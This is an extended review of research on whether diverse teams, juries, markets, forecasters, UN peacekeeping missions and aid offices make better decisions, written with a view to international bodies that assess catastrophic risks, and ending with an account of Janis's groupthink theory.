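In a hypothetical able team, two members share the same two skills and succeed with each of them 70 per cent of the time. Members of a varied team succeed only 50 per cent of the time, but each has two skills the other lacks, so the team covers four. On the hardest problems, which only one of twenty possible skills can solve, the varied team succeeds 10 per cent of the time and the able team 9.1 per cent. On the easiest problems, which any skill can solve, the able team succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the varied team 94 per cent. The differences are modest, but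 they support the idea that diversity is worth more when few approaches would work.

Diversity matters even more when a group has to stop every threat rather than solve one problem. Geller and Misiurewicz imagine an organisation with twenty weak points and two guards, who each watch ten points and stop 70 per cent of attacks on them. The guards stop 45.5 per cent of single attacks on random points if they watch the same ten, and 70 per cent if they watch different ones. When two points are attacked at once, they stop both attacks about 20 per cent of the time if they watch the same points and 49 per cent of the time if they divide them. A body that looks for unfamiliar dangers has a similar task, since a hazard that nobody is watching for will get through however skilled the watchers are.

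People who share ideas can gradually lose the variety that made sharing them useful. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated networks of people solving problems. Mixing people of different abilities worked best at every stage. But when people differed in what they knew, the network did best in the long run if those with similar knowledge worked near each other, because this kept the whole network more varied. This result gives some support for having several separate institutions with distinct outlooks, and suggests that they should not adopt each other's ideas too quickly.

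### Which results apply to a real risk body

The averaging results apply to a body that estimates a quantity with a true value, such as the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth or the number of Ebola cases next month. Its members must write down their estimates before hearing one another's, and someone must average them. The results don't apply to a treaty conference that bargains over a text. The body could estimate how strongly its members' errors are correlated by comparing their forecasts with what happened on many questions. It could not do this for human extinction, where the errors may be more strongly correlated. With so little data, members would probably rely on the same few models and historical cases.

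Condorcet's theorem applies when a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and its members judge mostly independently and recognise real warnings more often than not. An emergency committee comes closest to meeting these conditions, but it would have to collect votes before the discussion and give members different sources of information. It could check its record on real warnings only for dangers that occur fairly often.

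The Hong-Page result applies most naturally to technical work with a shared aim and a reliable test. Engineers designing a mission to deflect an asteroid can calculate whether a change to the trajectory is an improvement, and vaccine developers can reject a bad formula after a trial. In both cases a mistaken suggestion does little damage, because others can recognise it and go back to the previous version. This fits the model's assumption that the group never moves to a worse solution. The result applies less naturally to nuclear deterrence, because nobody can safely test a proposed change and governments do not agree on what would count as an improvement. In a body that works by consensus, one member can also block a better plan, which the model rules out.

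These results favour recruiting people who are competent at the task and whose mistakes differ from those of existing members. They give no reason to recruit people who know nothing about the subject, or to fill a panel with the highest scorers on a single test. Page argues that people of different races, sexes and ages often think differently, because training and experience partly shape how people think, but adds that the diversity must be relevant to the task. A group trying to save fuel may learn a lot from someone who thinks about the weight of a car's parts, but probably nothing from someone who thinks about the parts' colour.

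## Do varied groups decide better? Evidence from teams, juries, markets and forecasters

People with different backgrounds may not have different ideas, share them or recognise the best one, even though a model can be built on the assumption that they do. Researchers have compared varied and uniform teams since the 1960s, mostly in companies. Fewer studies have looked at jurors, traders, encyclopaedia editors and forecasters, whose work is closer to judging a risk.

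### Diversity and performance in work teams

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (2024), in which Wallrich, Opara and colleagues combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. They searched in 13 languages and registered their methods before collecting the data, which left them less room to pick an analysis that suited a preferred answer. For each result, they recorded the correlation between team diversity and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

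| Kind of diversity | What the studies mostly measured | Number of results | Average correlation | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender and age | 1,105 | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 |
| Cognitive | Level and subject of education | 747 | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 |
| Job-related | Length of service and function | 786 | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 |
| All | | 2,638 | 0.024 | 0.015 to 0.033 |

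All the averages are positive but far below 0.1, which Wallrich and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest correlation worth caring about. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in performance, while the overall correlation of 0.024 accounts for about 0.06 per cent.

A correlation of 0.024 means that knowing how varied a team is barely helps to predict how well it performs. Suppose we split a very large number of teams into a more varied half and a less varied half. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, 50.8 per cent of the more varied teams would perform above the median, compared with 49.2 per cent of the less varied ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the figures would be only 53 and 47 per cent.

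A body that guards against pandemics might still want such a small gain if it were cheap and reliable, but the correlation varies widely between settings. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that in 80 per cent of settings the true correlation lies between about −0.17 and 0.22. At the top of that range, 57 per cent of the more varied teams would perform above the median, and at the bottom only 45 per cent would. Findings for government offices are no more consistent than those for companies. Wallrich and colleagues cite one study that linked ethnic diversity to better performance in US federal agencies, and another that linked it to worse. These correlations also can't show that diversity causes better performance, because successful companies may find it easier to recruit widely.

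Journals may prefer striking results, which would distort an average of published studies. Wallrich and colleagues checked whether small studies reported different correlations from large ones, and whether particular kinds of result were missing. They found little sign that this had inflated the averages, except perhaps for demographic diversity. They estimated that only about 32 per cent of the expected clearly negative results on demographic diversity had been published, though this figure is very uncertain (13 to 73 per cent). The true average for demographic diversity may therefore be even lower than 0.014. Articles that set out to test the effect of diversity also reported higher correlations than articles that recorded it only as background information, so people who read only articles of the first kind will get too favourable an impression.

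These numbers are a weak test of the claim that varied worldviews help. Cognitive diversity in Wallrich and colleagues' analysis consists largely of differences in people's academic degrees, which need not bring different outlooks. Differences in values, which are closer to what defenders of varied worldviews have in mind, had no significant correlation with performance. Wallrich and colleagues also summarise a 2021 meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues, which combined 94 studies of differences in personality, values and culture. These differences had a correlation of −0.01 with performance and 0.14 with conflict.

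### Tasks and cultures that favour variety

Diversity was somewhat more useful for inventive work. The average correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for others, and the gap between measures of creativity or innovation and other measures was nearly identical. Differences in education and job, but not demographic differences, also mattered more when the task was complex, meaning that it required advanced education or extensive professional experience. This fits the models of problem-solving, in which a wider mix of people helps most when few approaches work.

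Diversity was also more positively related to performance in countries with low "power distance", where people are less willing to accept large inequalities of power. Differences in education and outlook were more positively related to performance in less collectivist countries, which put less emphasis on group cohesion. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that unusual views emerge more easily where authority is spread out and members feel less pressure to conform. This is plausible, but they had to use national scores because few studies recorded how authority worked inside the teams, and countries differ in many other ways.

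None of these conditions raised the average correlation to 0.1, and each of those that Wallrich and colleagues had preregistered explained less than 5 per cent of the variation between results. Joshi and Roh's earlier paper, *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*, combined 39 studies of 8,757 teams and found that very small effects doubled or tripled after accounting for industry, occupation and type of team. In their data, gender, ethnic and age diversity did more harm in teams that stayed together for a long time or whose members depended heavily on one another. Wallrich and colleagues, with far more data, confirmed neither pattern.

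Two popular ideas remain largely untested. Managers often hear that diversity works if people feel safe to speak up, but Wallrich and colleagues could not check this because too few of the 615 reports measured it. Others suspect that moderate diversity is best. Most studies that predicted a curved relationship reported finding it, but only one of these studies properly tested whether the curve turned downwards rather than levelling off.

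### More information or more division

Psychologists usually explain the weak average effect by saying that diversity has two opposite effects. Suppose a panel on animal diseases that might spread to people consists of five doctors and five vets. The vets may know of sick livestock that the doctors have not heard about, and the panel will judge the danger better if it discusses this thoroughly, which psychologists call "information elaboration". But the doctors may also come to see the vets as outsiders, sit together, and discount what the vets tell them, which is called "social categorisation". In the categorisation-elaboration model, which van Knippenberg and colleagues published in 2004, any difference between members can set off both processes, and division into camps also reduces the sharing of information.

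If the two effects cancelled out, studies that measured them separately should find both. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues looked for them in *It's about the process, not the product*, a meta-analysis of 406 effects from 38,304 teams. They found more social categorisation, the cost, in demographically diverse teams, but no support for a link between demographic diversity and information elaboration, the benefit that should offset it.

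In *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor used 218 studies to test both processes in a single statistical model. They looked at diversity of gender, age, ethnicity, function, education and experience. Ethnically diverse teams shared and discussed information slightly less, the opposite of what Reineke and colleagues had predicted. No other kind of diversity had a significant effect on either process, so there were no opposing effects to cancel out.

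These results don't fit the standard theory well, but they don't refute it. Traylor and colleagues studied only demographic differences, which may be a poor guide to what people know. Reineke and colleagues left out experiments, so their correlations could reflect how companies put teams together. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects*, a 2025 review, also argues that researchers have neglected how the social and informational processes affect each other, which was the central idea of the 2004 model. Listening to what members of varied groups say to each other would help, and jury researchers have done this.

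### When the majority behaves differently

Sommers (2006) recruited 200 people in Michigan, most of them during real jury duty, and formed 29 mock juries of six. About half of the juries were all White, and the rest had four White members and two Black members. Each jury watched a 30-minute summary of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. The jurors were then left alone together for up to an hour to reach a unanimous verdict, and their deliberations were filmed.

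The mixed juries deliberated for 51 minutes on average, compared with 38 for the all-White juries. They mentioned 30.5 of the 46 main facts of the case, compared with 25.9, and made 4.1 false statements about it, compared with 7.3. They also left fewer errors uncorrected. Some of the extra breadth came from talking longer, since the mixed juries raised slightly fewer new facts per minute. But talking longer would normally give people more chances to make mistakes, so the lower number of errors is more impressive than the extra breadth.

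Black jurors did not account for most of this difference. White jurors in mixed juries raised 5.3 facts each, compared with 4.3 in all-White juries, and made fewer errors. In private votes after the video, before anyone had spoken, 34 per cent of White jurors in mixed groups thought the defendant guilty, compared with 51 per cent in all-White groups. Seeing who else was in the room had apparently changed how they weighed the evidence.

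Sommers could not test whether mixed juries reached better verdicts, because only one jury convicted and the correct verdict in the real case is not certain. Seven of the 15 mixed juries failed to agree within the hour, compared with four of the 14 all-White ones, a difference too small to mean much. The effect may also be specific to race. White jurors who want to avoid seeming prejudiced have a reason to be careful when they judge a Black defendant alongside Black jurors. A panel of virologists may not feel similar pressure when a climatologist joins it.

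Two later experiments by Bergold, a criminal justice researcher, and Margaret Kovera found the same improvement in discussion. In one, 433 Black and White members of the public heard either a strong or a weak case against a defendant. Mixed juries reasoned about the evidence at a more advanced level, but all juries gave verdicts that matched the strength of the case, so the better reasoning had no visible effect on the verdicts. In the other, 329 students played a game with Monopoly money that made some of them feel temporarily richer and more powerful. Groups that combined richer and poorer players deliberated more thoroughly. The game gave nobody new expertise, which again suggests that variety can make people think harder without adding knowledge.

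Markets allow a better test of accuracy, because an experimenter can create a share with a known value. *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2014) did this with 180 traders in 30 markets in Southeast Asia and North America. The researchers randomly assigned traders to markets of six, in which either everyone belonged to the largest local ethnic group or at least one person came from a minority. The traders saw each other in a waiting room, then traded anonymously from separate cubicles for real money. They had all the information needed to calculate the shares' value.

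Prices matched the true values 58 per cent better in the diverse markets. Before trading, people in the two kinds of market were equally good at pricing. Trading then improved accuracy in the diverse markets and tended to reduce it in the uniform ones. People in the uniform markets were more likely to accept offers above the true value, and crashes there were more severe. Levine and colleagues think traders surrounded by their own ethnic group trusted each other's prices too much. As in the juries, minority members did not need special knowledge for the group to do better.

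This would matter to bodies that assess risks, because it suggests that diversity can make people's mistakes more independent as well as adding new opinions. But the study's evidence on that point is its weakest. Traders' errors appeared more correlated in uniform markets, although the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.07).

Varma, in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, objects that the uniform markets at both sites contained only members of the dominant ethnic group. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of uniformity from the effect of all the traders belonging to the majority. Levine and colleagues repeated the Southeast Asian experiment in North America and found a similar difference, but no other team appears to have repeated it, and 30 markets is a small sample for such a large effect.

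If the explanation is right, this benefit is limited to settings where suspicion is useful. Traders gain from doubting other people's prices, and members of a scientific panel may gain from doubting one another's estimates. But governments negotiating a ban on biological weapons need to trust one another enough to sign it, and the same suspicion could prevent an agreement. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that friction can lead to conflict and complicate collective decisions.

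### Political opponents working on one text

Race and ethnicity are at best rough signs of how people see the world. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, studied worldviews more directly. They used about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 to 1 according to how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism, then measured how widely scores varied among each article's editors. A program graded each article's quality from its content.

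Articles whose editors came from both ends of the political spectrum received higher grades, even after Shi and colleagues allowed for length, number of edits, and the number and experience of the editors. A one-unit increase in their measure of polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 18.6 for political articles, 2.1 for social issues and 1.9 for science.

The figure of 18.6 is less dramatic than it sounds because it applies to an increase of one unit, which is the difference between a group whose members all have the same score and a group divided equally between the two extremes. Among all the editors of political articles, the spread on this measure was only 0.04. An increase of 0.04 would raise the odds by about 12 per cent for a political article and by about 3 per cent for the other two subjects.

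The discussion pages suggest how opponents worked together. Compared with the least polarised third of groups, the most polarised third covered a 5.6 per cent narrower range of topics but used a 23 per cent more varied vocabulary. They argued for longer, with fewer outbursts of abuse, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as writing neutrally and citing sources. Shared rules of evidence gave them a way to settle disputes without agreeing on politics. A scientific panel could adopt similar rules before its members know which side the evidence will support.

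The scores measure editors' politics only roughly. Shi and colleagues compared them with the party that 28 American editors said they supported, and found a correlation of 0.35. Editors who wrote little about politics also received scores near zero, so a wide spread may partly mean that an article attracted committed writers. The editors were volunteers who could leave if they couldn't stand their opponents, whereas governments have to share the atmosphere even with governments they dislike.

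### Skill and participation in forecasting

Forecasting is closer to the work of a risk body, and events eventually show who was right. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) analysed 982 people in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. The organisers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in online teams of 12 to 15, whose members could discuss the evidence but entered their own forecasts.

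Ordinary teams forecast slightly better than individuals. The "top teams", which the organisers formed from the most accurate 2 per cent of the previous year's forecasters, did much better than both. To test whether being in a top team improved accuracy, Horowitz and colleagues compared forecasters who had just qualified for one with those who had just missed. The two groups had been almost equally accurate, but the next year those invited did better by about 0.27 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between forecasters on a question. Working in a top team therefore seems to have helped. But top teams provided training and excellent colleagues as well as the chance to discuss, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

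Horowitz and colleagues measured how widely team members took part, but not how varied the teams were. The forecasters as a whole were fairly similar: 83 per cent were men, 74 per cent were US citizens, and all had a university degree. In the top teams, the most active member typically wrote three to six times as many comments as the average member. In other teams, the most active member wrote at least eight times the average on about half of the questions. Teams in which more members commented were more accurate, although the benefit levelled off once about 40 per cent commented. Accurate teams may also have been more enthusiastic in the first place, so wider participation may not have caused all of the difference.

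The tournament is better evidence for choosing members by track record than by background. This agrees with the simulations by Grim and colleagues, in which experts did well when skill at one problem carried over to the next. The tournament also suggests that a group loses much of the value of its members, however it chose them, if one or two people do most of the talking.

Central banks also often leave decisions to committees. In a 2005 article, the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan had students adjust interest rates in a simulated economy, sometimes alone and sometimes in groups of five. The groups made better decisions on average and were no slower to react, whether they decided by majority or had to be unanimous. This favours committees over single decision-makers. But Blinder and Morgan did not vary the mix of members, so their experiment does not show whether a committee of five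 economists would do better or worse than one that included a historian and a trade unionist.

### From work teams to international bodies

An expert panel that advises on an outbreak is similar in size to a jury or a forecasting team, and its members also examine the same evidence and are free to change their minds. WHO's 2022 mpox committee had 16 members, within the limit of 25 that Wallrich and colleagues set for a team. For such panels, the experiments give some reason to expect that a mixed membership will lead to a more careful discussion, but less reason to expect a better conclusion, since only the market experiments both measured accuracy and compared mixed groups with uniform ones.

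A treaty conference is much further from the settings in these studies. Nearly 200 delegations cannot talk together as a team does, and delegates follow instructions from their governments. A juror who hears a convincing argument can simply change their vote, but a diplomat may need approval from a minister who has not heard the argument and may be thinking about elections. Colleagues in a company also have the same employer and, often, roughly the same goals. Nearly half of the samples that Wallrich and colleagues used were management teams, and researchers often judged these by the company's financial results. There is no similar measure that all governments would accept for a climate agreement.

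Another difference is that the forecasters learned their scores when each question closed, so they could see which colleagues to trust. Members of a body that tries to prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic rarely find out who was right. Without that information, a varied group may listen to its most confident or senior members instead of its most accurate ones, and so fail to use what the others know.

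The evidence on nationality and culture is more directly relevant, but modest. Wallrich and colleagues found a positive but very small correlation between differences in nationality and performance. They also report a 2010 meta-analysis in which Stahl and colleagues found that culturally diverse teams were more creative (a correlation of 0.16) but performed no better overall (−0.02). If this pattern holds for international bodies, a mix of cultures would help them more in imagining how a catastrophe might begin than in carrying out an agreed response.

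Comparing the records of existing global bodies is unlikely to settle the question, because there are far too few of them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 at the usual significance threshold, a researcher would need about 780 bodies, and for a correlation of 0.024 about 13,600. Experiments are more promising. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred mock emergency committees to have uniform or mixed membership, give them the evidence that was available early in past outbreaks, with names and places disguised, and score their forecasts against what happened. The cases would have to include false alarms, because otherwise a committee that sounded the alarm every time would score well.

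## Do varied international bodies perform better?

Researchers have studied whether the mix of people involved affects results, using records of dozens of peacekeeping missions and thousands of aid projects run by the United Nations, and of several hundred local environmental decisions. Unlike the experiments on juries and traders, this evidence comes from working institutions with real conflicts of interest, but it is limited because nobody assigned the mix of people at random.

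### Peacekeepers from few countries or many

The UN has no army, so it assembles each peacekeeping force from troops that governments volunteer. *Kinds of Blue* (Bove and Ruggeri, 2014) examined whether the mix of nationalities in UN missions in Africa affected how well they protected civilians between 1991 and 2008. It used 577 monthly observations of the number of civilians killed by governments or rebels.

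Drawing soldiers from many countries could help or harm a UN peacekeeping mission. Rich countries can supply helicopters and surveillance equipment, while others supply soldiers who are willing to take more risks. Contingents may also report each other's misconduct, which would help the mission keep the trust of local people. Missions learn about coming attacks largely from these people, who will not talk to soldiers they distrust. But soldiers answer to their own governments as well as to the UN. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, many contributing countries seldom agreed to use force to protect civilians, even when the UN's commanders ordered it.

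Bove and Ruggeri measured the mix in two ways. Fractionalisation is the probability that two peacekeepers picked at random come from different countries. If π is a country's share of the troops, and Σ means adding up over all the countries:

fractionalisation = 1 − Σπ²

Polarisation is highest when two countries supply half of the troops each:

polarisation = 4Σπ²(1 − π)

This is four-thirds of the probability that, out of three peacekeepers picked at random, exactly two come from the same country.

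The UN force in Rwanda had 926 troops in July 1994, about 40 per cent from Canada and 60 per cent from Ghana. Its fractionalisation was 1 − 0.16 − 0.36, or 0.48. Its polarisation was 4 × (0.16 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.4), or 0.96, close to the 0.95 that Bove and Ruggeri report. The force in Liberia in December 2003 had 8,837 troops from 29 countries, none of which supplied more than 19 per cent. The table compares these two missions with imaginary ones.

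| Force | Fractionalisation | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| One country | 0 | 0 |
| Rwanda, July 1994 (2 countries) | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Two countries, equal shares | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Five countries, equal shares | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Liberia, December 2003 (29 countries) | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Twenty countries, equal shares | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Bove and Ruggeri then estimated how civilian deaths varied with the composition of a mission. They controlled for the numbers of troops, police and observers, for recent fighting, and for permanent differences between missions. When fractionalisation was the only measure of composition, a rise of 0.1 was associated with about 7.5 per cent fewer civilian deaths. When they also controlled for the number of contributing countries, the estimate shrank slightly but was no longer statistically significant. When they added polarisation as well, the estimate fell almost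 to zero.

The result for polarisation was more robust. A 0.1 rise was associated with about 9 per cent fewer deaths, whether or not the model included the number of countries, and treating all NATO members as one country made little difference. With both measures in the model, polarisation was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and neither measure was significant when Bove and Ruggeri also weighted them by the distance between countries' capitals.

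They conclude that diversity saves lives, but this does not mean that a mission should recruit more countries. The number of contributing countries had no significant relationship with deaths in any of the main models. Beyond two equal contributors, adding countries in equal shares raises fractionalisation but lowers polarisation, which had the firmer link with fewer deaths. The study's strongest result therefore favours a few large contingents of similar size over many small ones. On the estimate for polarisation alone, civilian deaths would be about 40 per cent lower under a force divided like Rwanda's than under one divided like Liberia's, other things being equal. That figure is a poor basis for planning a mission, because the two wars had little in common.

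It is unclear why polarisation would help. Bove and Ruggeri suggest that a mission with a few large contingents may follow a more consistent strategy, but they had earlier warned that two large contributors could block each other's plans. They leave the explanation to further research.

### How violence affects who sends troops

The finding also depends on the force's composition affecting the violence, rather than the reverse. Bove and Ruggeri argue that composition is unlikely to depend on how severe a conflict is, because the UN takes what governments offer and does not plan the mix. Severity might affect how many countries contribute, but they control for that number. They also found no significant relationship between conditions before a mission began, such as the intensity of the fighting or earlier attacks on civilians, and the mission's fractionalisation or polarisation.

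The lack of central planning is a poor reason for confidence, because governments can assess the danger before they volunteer troops. They can also withdraw troops later. In April 1994 Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its contingent while the genocide continued. The violence therefore partly explains why the force had troops from two countries that July. A check on conditions before deployment cannot detect changes that happen after a mission begins. The check also had little data, because the UN had launched only about 50 missions worldwide since 1990.

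Withdrawals might explain why fractionalisation looked helpful at first, because missions keep more of their contributors where it is safer. They would not explain the result for polarisation, because they tend to leave a few large contingents in place when the killing is at its worst, which would make polarisation look harmful. But other events could make that result misleading. A ceasefire, for example, might both reduce the killing and persuade a second country to send a large contingent. Bove and Ruggeri accept that they cannot rule out hidden influences of this kind.

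### Closeness to commanders and local people

Members of a mission also differ in rank, and its soldiers differ from the people they protect. In *Composing Peace*, Bove, Ruffa and Ruggeri (2020) examined these differences in UN missions since the end of the Cold War, with case studies in Lebanon, Mali and the Central African Republic. They measured how far apart people's home countries were in language, geography and religion.

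Variety among the troops was again associated with less violence, as was distance between a mission's two leaders, the force commander and the civilian head. But closeness between the commander and the troops was generally associated with better results. Ruggeri (2022), in *Composing UN Operations, Composing Peace*, reports that missions protected civilians better when more of the soldiers came from the commander's country. A larger language difference between commander and troops may have made protection worse. Neither factor seemed to affect fighting between the warring armies.

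More civilians and combatants died where peacekeepers came from countries that were geographically and culturally further from the host country. Larger differences in wealth and political institutions were associated with fewer deaths, although those results were less robust.

A reasonable interpretation is that variety helps among people who check one another's work, and does harm where people must pass on orders or information quickly. Soldiers need to understand their commander, and they need villagers to tell them about an approaching militia. Alternatively, a country that supplies many of the troops may be more likely to get one of its generals appointed, and may also care more about the mission's success. In that case, the country's commitment would explain both the shared nationality and the better protection.

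It is also unclear how much contact soldiers from different countries have in diverse missions. Missions often give each country its own area to patrol, so soldiers from twenty countries may rarely meet. Ruggeri suggests putting companies or even platoons from different countries together in one area. This would give contingents more chances to watch and learn from each other, but also more chances for misunderstanding. The statistics describe the mix of whole missions, so they cannot show whether mixing smaller units would work.

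### Staff who know the country

*Bureaucratic Representation in Global Governance* (2021) gives early results from data on more than 10,000 staff at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank between 2000 and 2021, focusing on positions of authority. Over that period, the staff became more varied in nationality but less varied intellectually, judging by where and what they had studied. Membership diversity therefore grew while worldview diversity may have shrunk.

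Staff lists cannot show whether the narrowing made the two institutions' decisions worse. Studies of aid projects come closer, because evaluators judge afterwards how well each project did. For *The Power of Locality* (2025), Eckhard, Korb and colleagues collected 5,176 evaluations of projects by five UN agencies, including the children's fund UNICEF and the World Food Programme. They used a language model to classify the sentences in each report as positive, negative or neutral. Each project's score was the share of positive sentences, excluding neutral ones. They then compared the scores with the proportion of locally hired staff in the relevant offices.

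Projects did slightly better where more of the staff were local. A 25-percentage-point rise in the local share went with a 2.5-point rise in the share of positive sentences. The difference between "moderately unsatisfactory" and "moderately satisfactory" on the World Bank's scale is about 8 points. The link was more consistent for local professionals, whom agencies hire partly for their knowledge of the country, than for clerical and support staff. In interviews in Lebanon, UN staff said that local colleagues remembered earlier projects, knew whom to approach and could explain how different communities would see a plan.

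This is evidence for local knowledge more than for variety. Locals already made up 79 per cent of the staff on average, so raising their share usually makes an office less varied in nationality. The Lebanese staff did disagree among themselves, though, and one interviewee in an office where 80 per cent of staff were nationals said that everyone there read the same information differently. The evaluators' scores may also be too generous, the sample includes only reports in English, and Eckhard and colleagues inferred which offices had worked on a project from how often the report mentioned their locations.

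Local staff helped most in moderately fragile countries, although the researchers had expected them to be most useful in the most fragile ones, where conditions change quickly and official data are poor. One possible reason is that agencies give local staff less freedom to act in dangerous places. Similarly, Honig (2020) found in *Information, power, and location* that placing World Bank staff in the recipient country had little effect by itself on a project's success, but giving field staff more power to decide did affect results.

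Managers have long feared that staff who work in their own country will favour friends and officials there. Heinzel (2021), in *Divided loyalties?*, tested this on more than 50,000 contracts from World Bank projects. Local firms won more of the contracts when the supervisor was working in their own country. But these supervisors' contracts were less likely to go through restricted procedures that shut out competitors, a common warning sign of corruption, whereas favouritism should have made such procedures more common. Heinzel concludes that the supervisors used their knowledge to find suitable local firms, which the Bank wants to support. A corrupt supervisor could still rig an open competition, so the test makes favouritism less likely but doesn't rule it out.

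Other research on the World Bank suggests that experience matters more than origin. Eckhard and colleagues cite Heinzel's finding that projects did better when their leaders had more experience of the country. *A Puzzle with Missing Pieces* found that staff experience with earlier World Bank projects was a key factor, while age, education and location did not matter. An organisation that picked its staff only to represent many countries could miss both kinds of experience.

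### Independence from governments

Lall (2017), in *Beyond institutional design*, argues that the main obstacle to good performance by international organisations is governments using them to promote narrow national interests. A common theory instead blames officials for pursuing their own aims when governments do not watch them closely. Lall built the first quantitative dataset on the organisations' performance, combining official evaluations by governments with a survey of staff. In the data, organisations with more freedom to set policy independently of governments performed better.

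The governments that found an organisation cannot guarantee this freedom by writing it into the rules. According to Lall, it depends on certain lasting alliances with non-state partners and on the technical complexity of the work, presumably because governments find complicated work harder to direct. Lall supports the argument by comparing organisations that deal with food security.

The finding suggests that two kinds of breadth, which supporters of inclusion often group together, may have different effects. Giving more governments a share in controlling an organisation may bring in more national interests that compete with its purpose, while working with more partners outside government may protect it from those interests and also brings in knowledge. A pandemic body might therefore gain from close links with hospitals and research groups in many countries, even if it would lose from giving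 each country's minister a say in its daily work.

The comparison does not follow organisations as they gain or lose independence, so other explanations are possible. Governments may interfere less with organisations that already work well, and staff of a successful organisation may feel freer than they are. Independence also carries a danger that hardly arises with food agencies. An organisation that could order a halt to dangerous research, or approve an attempt to cool the planet, might do enormous harm if it were wrong and no government could stop it.

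### Public participation in environmental decisions

Local environmental decisions often involve residents, companies and campaign groups as well as officials. Hundreds of researchers have described individual cases, such as a plan for a river or a dispute over a waste site. In a "case survey", a team reads many of these descriptions and scores each on the same questions to look for patterns across them.

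In 2002, Thomas Beierle, an American policy researcher, published a survey of 239 cases in which people other than officials took part in a decision. He asked whether the decision was better than what would otherwise have happened, whether participants had contributed new information, ideas or analysis, and whether they had access to scientific advice. Most of the cases contained evidence of improvement. More intensive processes, in which participants worked towards a consensus, tended to produce better decisions. But the survey included no decisions that officials made alone, so it could not compare the two kinds.

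In *Pathways to Implementation*, Jager, Newig and colleagues (2019) scored 305 decisions on how strongly they protected the environment and whether anyone carried them out. The cases came from 22 Western democracies (according to Jager, Kochskämper and Newig's separate account of the data) and ranged from little participation to a great deal. Participation generally went with stronger protection, especially where participants discussed the issues intensively and had some real power over the decision. Part of the benefit seemed to arise because participants' views moved closer together and they gained the skills and knowledge to take part.

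A closer study of three water-planning cases supports this. Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues (2017), in *Can participation improve environmental governance?*, found that the most effective plans came from a process with two-way discussion, good facilitation and voluntary commitments by the participants. In all three cases, people also learned about water management and came to trust each other more.

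These are features of how people took part, and inviting a wider range of people would not provide them. A public hearing where three hundred people speak for two minutes each includes more outlooks than a working group of twenty, but it allows almost no discussion. The importance of real power also complicates Stevenson's view that outsiders may not need a vote, since people who can change a decision have more reason to prepare for it and to carry it out. However, officials may hand over power mainly where they expect people to agree, in which case the easier subject would partly explain the better results.

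Case surveys depend on what other people chose to write down. Researchers who study participation often approve of it, and successes make more interesting articles than uneventful meetings. Counting stronger protection as higher quality is also a problem, because the strictest rule is not always the best. A plan that cleaned up a stream at enormous expense would score well even if the same money could have saved a lake.

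### What carries over to catastrophic risks

An outbreak of a disease such as Ebola is the global risk most like these cases. Investigators need patients' families to tell them who else is ill, just as peacekeepers need villagers to tell them about a militia. They also depend on supplies and staff that governments volunteer. Local staff, leaders whom the responders understand, and partners with the power to adapt a plan would probably help in an outbreak. Much less of this applies to asteroids, because astronomers can calculate an orbit without winning anyone's trust, and no local community has special knowledge of where an asteroid comes from.

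The findings on participation are also relevant to agreements that many states must carry out. The ozone treaty gained its most important missing members after developing countries received money and more votes. Similarly, in the environmental cases, people with influence over a decision were more willing to act on it. But participants in a river plan live near one another and will meet again, while a government that dislikes a biological weapons agreement can refuse to sign it, or sign and cheat in secret.

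Peacekeepers and aid workers, like the forecasters, get frequent feedback. The local knowledge that makes staff useful comes from earlier projects and violence. Nobody has that kind of experience of an engineered pandemic or a large nuclear war, so an organisation cannot get it by hiring from more places.

Average results may also be a poor guide to catastrophes. Bove and Ruggeri report that their results hardly changed when they left out Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where governments had killed exceptionally large numbers of civilians. The average is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on these two extreme cases, but they were also the cases most like a catastrophe. A mix of troops that slightly reduces the killing in an ordinary month could still fail completely in the worst one if several contributors withdrew their troops when the danger became serious.

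## Does uniform thinking cause failures?

When a government or an international body fails badly, investigators often conclude that its members thought too much alike. This is usually called groupthink, a term that the writer William H. Whyte coined in 1952 and the psychologist Irving Janis developed into a theory twenty years later. If likeness among members causes groupthink, a more varied membership should prevent some disasters. But a group can also agree too early because its leader has announced a preference or because dissent is bad for careers, and new members might not change either.

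### Janis's theory

Janis used the word groupthink for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. He developed the theory from case studies of American policy. According to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, his two main examples were the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

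In the theory, cohesion is dangerous mainly when the group is also cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a favourite option, lacks a methodical way of comparing options, or has members who share a social background and ideology. Stress adds to the danger. The group then overestimates its own power and morality, explains away warnings and stereotypes its opponents. Members keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects, so the group examines few options, ignores the risks of the one it prefers and makes no plan for failure.

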